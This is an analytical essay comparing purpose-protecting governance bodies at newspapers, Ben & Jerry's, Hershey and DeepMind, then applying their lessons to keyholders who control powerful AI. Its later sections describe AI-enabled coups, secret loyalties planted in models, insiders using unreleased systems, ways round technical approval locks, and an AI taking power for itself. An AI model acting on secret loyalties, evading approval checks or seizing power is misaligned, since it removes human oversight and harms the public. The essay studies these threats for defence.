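OpenAI and Anthropic are only two cases, and their governing bodies have had few chances to refuse anything. Newspapers, an ice-cream maker and a chocolate company have for much longer had boards, committees or trusts with a written power to protect a purpose. When these bodies openly fought an owner, the owner usually won, often in a way the rules did not clearly cover.

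### Two editors who resigned

In 1981 Rupert Murdoch, who already owned two British tabloids, agreed to buy The Times and The Sunday Times. To win approval he made several promises, which Times Newspapers (1981) published. Under these promises, nobody could appoint or remove an editor, or sell either paper, without the agreement of a majority of the company's "independent national directors", and the owner could not tell the editors what to print. According to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, the government consented to the takeover only on condition that the company wrote these directors and their veto over any sale into its articles of association.

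The independent directors won their first dispute with Murdoch. Within about a year, his managers moved ownership of the two titles to his main British company. Harold Evans, then editor of The Times, later told the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the press, under oath that only two of the nine directors had attended the board meeting that approved the transfer. He said the independent directors were so angry that they forced Murdoch to reverse it (*Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012* (2012)). The trade secretary, John Biffen, had also told Parliament that a transfer without the independent directors' consent might not be valid (Hansard (1982)).

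In March 1982 Murdoch wanted Evans out. By Evans's account, four of the five independent directors then in office supported Evans, which was enough to block a dismissal. Murdoch had asked them to approve Evans's resignation, and they had replied that he would have to ask Evans. Murdoch then announced that Evans had resigned, while Evans insisted that he was still the editor, in what TIME's *Evans is out in London* called a "four-day farce". Evans eventually resigned, with a payment reported to be about $450,000.

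Evans told the inquiry that he could have stayed and fought but no longer wanted to. He said he had never received the budget he was promised, Murdoch was summoning his staff without telling him, and managers had told him not to send a reporter to a fire without written authorisation. *Sir Harold Evans* (Ponsford, 2012) reports that Murdoch told the same inquiry he had removed Evans because of an "insurrection" among the staff. Evans was recalling events from 30 years earlier and clearly still resented them, but TIME had also reported in 1982 that Murdoch forced him out. Biffen told Parliament that nobody had broken the conditions, since Evans could have taken his case to the directors and chose not to (Hansard, 1982). Biffen was right about the rules, but they protected an editor from dismissal, and Murdoch could get around them by making the job unbearable.

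The Bancroft family got a much tighter contract in 2007, when it sold Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, to Murdoch's News Corporation. News Corporation's *Agreement* set up a special committee of five people independent of both families. The committee had to approve the appointment or removal of three senior editors, and any change in their pay, duties or place of work that could amount to forcing them out. Evans had complained of roughly this treatment. Committee members could see whatever company records they reasonably requested, hire lawyers at the company's expense, publish their findings in the Journal and ask a court to enforce their decisions. Nobody could reduce these powers unless 80% of the members agreed.

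Within months, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, had resigned. NBC News' *Wall St. Journal editor's resignation questioned* reports that the company had told him two weeks earlier that it wanted a change, and that he accepted a job as a consultant to News Corporation. The committee's members first heard about the resignation on 21 April 2008, when Murdoch telephoned each of them. They complained that this "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", but decided there was no practical way to "unresign" him, according to *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) in the journalism review CJR.

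The committee could have argued in court that Brauchli's resignation was really a removal. Jane Kirtley, a media law specialist, publicly questioned whether he had left voluntarily (Talking Biz News (2008)). But Brauchli called it "my voluntary resignation", so the committee's most important witness would have supported the other side. A veto over someone's dismissal has little effect once that person prefers to leave, and an owner can often afford to make leaving attractive.

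In May the committee approved Robert Thomson, the publisher whom Murdoch had brought over from London, as the new managing editor. According to WARC, it expressed concern about his part in Brauchli's departure but also called him an "excellent choice". It obtained a change in the rules on when the company must tell it about such moves. CJR's *WSJ‘s Committee of the Absurd* (2008) pointed out that the agreement relied on editors to bring their complaints to the committee, and that Thomson, who took holidays with Murdoch, would never do so.

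The directors of The Times were more effective when Murdoch's company needed their approval. In December 2012 another editor of The Times, James Harding, left after hearing that Murdoch wanted to replace him. Press Gazette reported that the independent directors then declined to approve permanent editors for the two papers because they were worried about the promises of 1981. They approved the editors in 2013, after the company assured them in writing that it would keep the papers separate (InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed*). This was a real concession, although the company's chosen editors had been doing the jobs as acting editors in the meantime.

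The scheme ended when the government, which had relaxed the company's conditions in 2019, removed them in February 2022. The directors had held their veto for about 40 years but had no power to block this decision. UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022) explains that the competition regulator expected the release to help the papers' finances significantly, while the media regulator expected little harm to the diversity of the press. *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end* (Tobitt, 2022) reports that seventeen directors resigned within weeks and that the company proposed a smaller committee to handle disputes about independence.

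### A parent company that changed the board

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 under a merger agreement that left the ice-cream maker with an independent board to protect the brand's integrity and social mission. The founders had insisted on this. Fried and Reiter discuss the two companies' conflict over sales in Israel and the West Bank. It reached court in 2022, when Ben & Jerry's sued to stop Unilever from selling the local rights to an Israeli businessman (Fortune, 2022), and further disputes followed.

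By 2026 the argument was about who could sit on Ben & Jerry's board. Unilever had spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum, and a new nine-year term limit applied to directors already serving. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that the limit had disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and that six of the eight members had gone. The two who remained had ties to Magnum and to Unilever, its major shareholder. Magnum says the directors had become "ineligible" and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

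Mittal had joined the board in 2008, so a nine-year limit introduced at the start would have ended her service long before. The parent company introduced the limit in the middle of a lawsuit and applied it to the people suing, which makes it hard to see as a neutral reform, even though there is a reasonable case for term limits on people who answer to nobody. In a separate lawsuit, Mittal alleges that Unilever had first tried to intimidate her into leaving voluntarily (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)). If so, Unilever tried the same approach that had worked with Evans and Brauchli.

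Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation also lost its funding from the parent company and joined the board's lawsuit in March 2026 (McQuiston, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). On 21 August, federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026).

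This exposes a serious weakness in protecting a purpose by contract. Ben & Jerry's is a party to the merger agreement, but the only people left on its board are the parent's people, who are unlikely to want to sue the parent. The claims about payments and board governance are continuing, so the former directors may yet win something. But they have been out of office since January at the latest, and the brand has carried on without them.

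### An attorney general who overruled the trustees

The Hershey Trust had a stronger position than any of these bodies because it had no owner above it. Milton Hershey set it up about a century ago to pay for a school for needy children, and it controlled his chocolate company. In July 2002 it announced that it was considering selling its controlling stake. The trust held about a third of the company's shares and three-quarters of the votes, and said it had a duty to diversify (Education Week, 2002). More than half of its $5.4 billion endowment was in Hershey stock (Just Food), so a long slump at the company would have hurt the school's funding.

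Former pupils, local residents and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed a sale. Fox News reported that Fisher asked a court to stop it and that the trust's lawyer said Fisher was exceeding his authority. In September Judge Warren Morgan ordered a halt while he considered the case, because a sale might irreparably harm the town. PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale* describes the order as a surprise. Komoroski explains that an appeals court upheld it and that the trustees then dropped the sale as part of a settlement. They gave up a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and promised not to sell control without a court's approval.

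The episode took less than three months. Fisher had the same advantage as the attorneys general who later reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, because no buyer wants to pay $12.5 billion for shares that a judge may order it to return.

It is less clear that Fisher protected the right purpose. The trust existed for the school, but he argued mainly about the town, whose residents could vote for him because he was then running for governor. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and use the case to criticise how attorneys general supervise charities. Sitkoff later complained to Fortune (2016) that the trust was still exposing money meant for needy children to unnecessary risk.

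That estimate measures the company's market value and leaves out what the town would have lost. The school's endowment still reached $12.1 billion by 2016, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, though it might have grown just as much in a diversified portfolio. In any case, an outside enforcer can be powerful and still pursue a purpose other than the one in the trust deed.

When the food company Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey in 2016, Hershey's directors unanimously refused. The trust by then held 81% of the votes, so no sale could happen without the trust's approval, even though it was under investigation itself (Fortune (2016)).

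### DeepMind asked too late

After Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders sought a check of this kind, negotiating for years for more independence. They proposed a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those nonprofits use, reportedly because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had invested. It ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Two years later, Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI team.

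Timing probably explains much of this. The Bancrofts and the founders of Ben & Jerry's obtained their protections when a buyer still wanted something from them, and Murdoch needed a minister's consent. DeepMind's leaders asked for theirs from Google, which already owned the laboratory and was paying its bills. Google never allowed a separate body, so their failure doesn't show that such a body would have lost a later conflict.

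### Comparing the five cases

| Body | Power | Control over its own membership | Access to information | Outside enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times independent directors | Veto over hiring and dismissing editors and selling the papers | Nominated successors; the chairman could object, but only for four months | Seats on the holding company's board and regular meetings with editors | A minister, who took no action over Evans | Reversed the transfer of titles; lost Evans; won written promises in 2013; abolished in 2022 |
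| Dow Jones special committee | Veto over hiring and removing three editors | Chose successors, subject to the company's reasonable approval | Very wide on paper, but heard late about Brauchli | A court, if the committee sued | Lost Brauchli; approved the owner's choice; still exists |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Protection of the brand and social mission | Lost it through the disputed term limit | Seats on the board until its members left | A court, but the directors could not sue for the company | Most members gone; part of the lawsuit continues |
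| Hershey Trust | Most of the company's votes | The same people ran the trust company and the school | Ample, since the trustees planned the sale themselves | The attorney general and a court | Gave up the sale; kept control |
| DeepMind's proposed structure | None granted | None | None | None | Google refused it |

Bodies with a veto over one kind of decision did worst when the owner could get the same result another way. Murdoch needed the directors' consent to dismiss an editor but not to accept a resignation. The directors got more when the company needed their approval, as in 2013, because it could not make the appointments permanent by waiting.

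Holding the votes seems safer than relying on a contract with whoever holds them. In this respect Anthropic's trust is closer to Hershey's than to the board of Ben & Jerry's. But the Hershey trustees were never trying to refuse something their own staff and funders wanted. In 2002 they wanted the deal themselves, and in 2016 the company's directors agreed that it should stay independent. The case shows that votes can keep a buyer out for decades, which is easier than restraining a company's managers.

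Good access to information did not help the Dow Jones committee much either. It could demand almost any document, but it had to know there was something to ask about, and the people who knew did not tell it for two weeks.

### Cases that never made the news

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous for something going wrong. If an owner gives up a plan because a committee would object, there is usually no lawsuit or resignation to report. The six independent directors of The Times made this argument in 2011. Their *Witness Statement* (Bagnall, Eccles and colleagues) compared their role to a nuclear deterrent and said that editors had never used their right to a formal appeal. It also said that both papers had freely covered the phone-hacking scandal at another Murdoch newspaper, the kind of success an outsider would miss. However, the directors were assessing their own usefulness,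 and they admitted that an owner could remove an editor "by means other than dismissal".

Quiet failures also leave little trace, so the public record could make these bodies look either weaker or stronger than they are. Suppose 100 companies have such bodies, and 15 of the bodies get into a public fight, which 10 of them lose. If 70 of the other 85 deter their owners and 15 give way in private, the bodies succeed in 75 companies. If 15 deter their owners and 70 give way, they succeed in only 20. The 15 public fights would look the same in both cases.

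Research on foundation-owned companies avoids some of this problem because it covers ordinary companies as well as notorious ones. Such companies are common in northern Europe and include the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. They belong to nonprofit foundations whose boards often choose their own successors. Economic theory predicts that the companies will be badly run, since no investor can remove the people in charge. Earlier studies of profits, growth and share returns found that they did about as well as other companies on average, or slightly better.

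Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long‐term owners*, asked whether foundation ownership makes companies plan further ahead. The working-paper version reports that foundation-owned companies change owners much less often, borrow less, score higher on an index of long-term behaviour and survive longer. This is good evidence against one of the worries behind the consent view, that a self-appointed body at the top must ruin a business.

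This does not show that foundations cause companies to last. Founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already successful, and such a company would probably have survived longer anyway. These companies also have low debt and so depend less on outside money, whereas AI developers need enormous amounts of it. Thomsen himself argues in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that the model needs exceptional leadership and strong governance to work.

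The same research found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often than other companies. The foundations may choose better managers, be more patient with them, or be reluctant to confront them. A foundation that owns a brewery can usually serve its purpose by keeping the brewery profitable, so it seldom has to choose between its purpose and profit. To learn whether such bodies can restrain a company, researchers would need to find cases where a foundation's purpose required the company to give up a large profit, and count how often the company did so.

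## What boardroom tests say about keyholders for powerful AI

OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. Researchers who study the misuse of AI worry that a leader could someday need so few people that employees' refusal to cooperate would no longer matter. A handful of keyholders might then be the only people who could still block the leader.

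### When leaders need fewer people

People trying to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, calls this need for cooperation a "natural check", because an order fails if enough people refuse it. AI could remove the check by doing the work of those who refuse.

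*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* raised this worry in 2014, arguing that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that governments can't antagonise their own police and armies too much, because those forces could overthrow them or stand aside while others did. Automation would make governments less dependent on those forces, and AI surveillance might let a state break up protests before they grew large enough to matter.

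*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group might seize a country. Military or political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could give a system secret loyalties that testers miss, and the armed forces might then adopt it. A few insiders could also keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning until they were ready to act. The report recommends rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to AI systems for several parties instead of one.

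*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI that companies use internally, describes how this might start inside an AI company. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next system and gradually start using it for their own purposes. A veto over releases would not stop them, because they never release anything.

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, makes a similar argument about governments in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which gives his own views rather than the company's. He points out that states have needed people to fight for them and pay taxes, but autonomous weapons and the output of data centres might replace both. Written rules alone would then be what James Madison called "parchment barriers". Ball wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest, but he opposes spreading power as widely as possible,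 since that would let any malicious person do enormous harm.

None of this has happened, and the argument is stronger for office work than for coups, because a coup takes physical force and people still supply most of it. The OpenAI crisis was a dispute over who should run a company, so it is only indirect evidence about who could stop someone from seizing a state.

Later replies make the role of keyholders less certain. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that rival companies' models, and eventually models that anyone can download, will match its hacking abilities. A smaller group could then disrupt a country at a critical moment, and keyholders at one company could not stop a group using another company's model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting such a coup would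 have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to control those systems, so they might make it easy for the AI to take power for itself. If that is right, keyholders who stop an ambitious leader also reduce the risk from uncontrolled AI.

Hadshar has since questioned, in an interview quoted by Qureshi, whether checks that developed over centuries at human speed will still work at AI speed. Part-time trustees are an obvious example of a check that works at human speed. If AI systems can carry out a plan in an afternoon, keyholders will matter mainly where nothing can proceed until they answer.

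### Three kinds of key

Keyholders may be able to appoint and remove leaders, veto a particular decision, or jointly authorise a technical action that a computer system will not carry out until enough of them have approved it. A laboratory could arrange joint authorisation by splitting a cryptographic secret into seven parts, so that any four unlock the system and any three reveal nothing. The lock might apply to copying a model, giving someone unrestricted access to it, or changing the rules it follows.

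OpenAI's board in 2023 and Anthropic's trust held mainly the power to appoint and remove leaders. OpenAI's safety committee can veto releases. No governing body at either company is publicly known to hold a technical key, so any conclusion about such keys has to be inferred from what happened with the appointment and veto powers.

A staff walkout is least effective against keyholders whose approval is technically required to unlock a model. A new chief executive needs staff, but keyholders can refuse to unlock a model without anyone's help. Employees and investors can still press them to approve, but resigning would not unlock the model. A veto without a technical lock gives less protection, because it works only if managers obey it or a court makes them.

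The ways of getting around a board's veto would also work against keyholders with little change. Murdoch got editors to resign instead of dismissing them. Similarly, someone who wanted to use a locked model could look for another copy, persuade an engineer to alter the software that checks approvals, or train a similar model outside the system. A hacker who stole enough credentials could unlock the model without persuading anyone. In 2023 Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so a lock on OpenAI's own copy might have achieved little.

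Technical keys should keep keyholders better informed. Managers could withhold information from the Dow Jones committee, but a model stays locked unless a request reaches the keyholders. However, the person who wants approval also writes the request. Keyholders who receive dozens of requests a month labelled "routine test" will probably stop reading them carefully, and an improper request could carry the same label.

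Whatever power keyholders have, it matters who can appoint and remove them. Ben & Jerry's lost most of its independent directors because of a disputed term limit, and whoever issues the credentials for a technical lock could replace its keyholders in minutes. A leader who planned to misuse a model might even welcome a new safety body if its members were friends.

The boardroom cases are a poor guide to mistakes that nobody can undo. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and then took him back, but keyholders who let someone copy a powerful model can't get it back by voting again. Someone who is refused a copy can also keep trying, and needs to succeed only once.

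### How shared pressure weakens seven keyholders

Imagine seven keyholders facing an improper request, each with a 0.62 chance of resisting it. If any four of them can approve the request, it takes four refusals to stop it. If all seven must approve, one refusal is enough. When the keyholders decide independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least *k* of *n* people resist:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

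Here *X* is the number who resist, *p* is each person's chance of resisting, and the term in large brackets is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. The chance of four or more refusals is the sum of the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven: 0.284 + 0.278 + 0.151 + 0.035, or about 75%. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 minus the chance that everyone gives way (0.38⁷), or about 99.9%.

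But keyholders may all face the same threat, such as the collapse of the company. If a shared pressure is present 30% of the time and cuts each person's chance of resisting from 0.8 to 0.2, their average chance is still 0.62 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), but the results are worse under either rule.

| Refusals needed to stop the request | Always 0.62, independent | Pressure absent | Pressure present | Average with shared pressure |
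|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 74.8% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 68.7% |
| One of seven | 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 79.0% | 93.7% |

Both rules' failure rates rise by about six percentage points, but the change matters far more for the single-refusal veto. Its failure rate rises from about one in 900 requests to about one in 16, making failure about 55 times as frequent. The four-refusal rule's failure rate rises from a quarter to a little under a third.

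The single-refusal veto fails only if all seven people give way. That is extremely unlikely when their reasons for giving way are unrelated, but a shared pressure affects everyone on the same day. Under that pressure, each person gives way with probability 0.8, so all seven give way 21% of the time. Since the pressure is present 30% of the time, the veto fails about 6.3% of the time overall.

Adding keyholders helps much less when they all face the same pressure. With 15 independent keyholders, a single-refusal veto would fail less than once in a million requests. Under the shared pressure, it would still fail about 1% of the time. If the pressure were strong enough to make everyone give way, the veto would fail 30% of the time, however many keyholders there were. Someone who made ten separate attempts against the seven keyholders, with the pressure arising independently each time, would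 get through at least once nearly half the time.

The single-refusal veto still protects much better in a crisis, since it stops 79% of improper requests under pressure and the four-refusal rule stops only 3%. But it also blocks more proper requests. If each keyholder wrongly refuses a proper request 5% of the time, a single-refusal veto blocks about 30% of proper requests, while the four-refusal rule blocks about one in 5,000. A laboratory could accept the 30% rate for a rare, irreversible action, but not for its daily work.

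These probabilities are invented, and we can't estimate real ones from the OpenAI crisis. The crisis does show that one threat can affect a whole board, since all four directors faced the collapse of the same company. The number of keyholders is therefore a poor measure of how safe a lock is. It would be better to choose people with different employers and sources of income, and to have each of them answer before learning what the others decided. They could still discuss the request beforehand, though a persuasive colleague might then mislead them all.

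The same problem affects Anthropic's proposal for restoring the check that soldiers and officials used to provide. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. It absolutely prohibits Claude from helping with the most flagrant attempts, but admits that it has no full solution to the wider problem. A million copies of one model could do the work of a million people without making independent decisions. A trick that worked on one copy would probably work on the others, and a change in training could affect them all. It would therefore make sense to require a technical key for changes to a model's rules, and to have outside auditors check for the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

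### Staff leverage when AI does most of the work

Employees still had considerable leverage in 2026. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that the best researchers were so scarce that some had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers, and the company backed bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI said it took its positions because its technology was advancing so quickly. Both probably mattered, as did outside political pressure.

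The companies also still needed long hours from their staff. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described development pushes that lasted for weeks and took more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, feared that research might begin to escape human direction, but researchers still had to give the AI ideas and guide it, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of interviews in New York Magazine.

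If AI did most of this work, leaders would be harder to stop. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, Wright (2026) describes employees who suspect that their leaders care too much about winning the race, and some who want all new training to stop. The report relies on anonymous interviews by Axios, so it doesn't show how common these views are. A chief executive who depends on these employees has to bargain with them, but could let them leave if AI did their work. The limited success over Brockman's political donations might also be harder to repeat. Stan reports that Brockman told staff the issue had become "so much of a distraction", but employees' objections wouldn't distract a company that didn't need their attention.

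Keyholders would also have fewer witnesses in a laboratory with few human employees. Murati, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner all took concerns to OpenAI's directors, but in such a laboratory the evidence might consist mostly of computer logs kept by the chief executive's own systems. A board could have full legal rights to see the logs and still not know whether they were complete.

A walkout would be less likely to defeat a board if AI did most of the company's work. If AI had done nine-tenths of OpenAI's work in November 2023, the company might have carried on with the few who stayed, even if the 745 employees who signed the letter threatening to quit had left. The directors could have told customers that their products would keep working. They would also have had time to publish their reasons for firing Altman and find a permanent successor, instead of having to choose within days between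 reinstating him and losing almost all their staff.

Other forms of the exit threat would remain, however. An AI workforce needs enormous amounts of computing power, so the board would have less to fear from its employees but more from the companies that supply that power, which could become as hard to replace as the engineers were. Microsoft might not have needed to hire OpenAI's staff if it had its own AI workers and a licence to the technology. Investors could still withhold money.

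The board would also have to gain control of the AI workforce. A new chief executive can ask human employees to recognise the board's decision, and the employees can check whether it is lawful. AI systems might keep following the old chief executive's instructions if they still accepted that person's credentials, and the board's power to appoint leaders would then depend on control of the credentials. Because managers set up the systems and run them every day, automation would probably favour the chief executive unless someone had arranged in advance for control to pass automatically when the board voted.

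Before AI can do nearly everything, there may be a period when a laboratory can replace most of its staff but still needs a few dozen exceptional researchers. Those researchers would have more leverage than ever, because the company would have nobody else to direct the work. Agreeing among themselves would be easier than it was for OpenAI's 770 employees in 2023, but a chief executive could also buy their support more easily. They would effectively be keyholders, though nobody had appointed them and they would have no duty to explain their decisions.

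Automatic transfer of control would create the opposite danger. Four directors with an obedient AI workforce could replace a chief executive in an afternoon, and no employee could make them reconsider. People who thought the old OpenAI board had too much power would have a much stronger case against this one. If the same directors also held the technical keys, they could become the small group that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. It would be safer to let the board choose the chief executive and to entrust the keys to the company's most dangerous systems to a separate body that includes outsiders.
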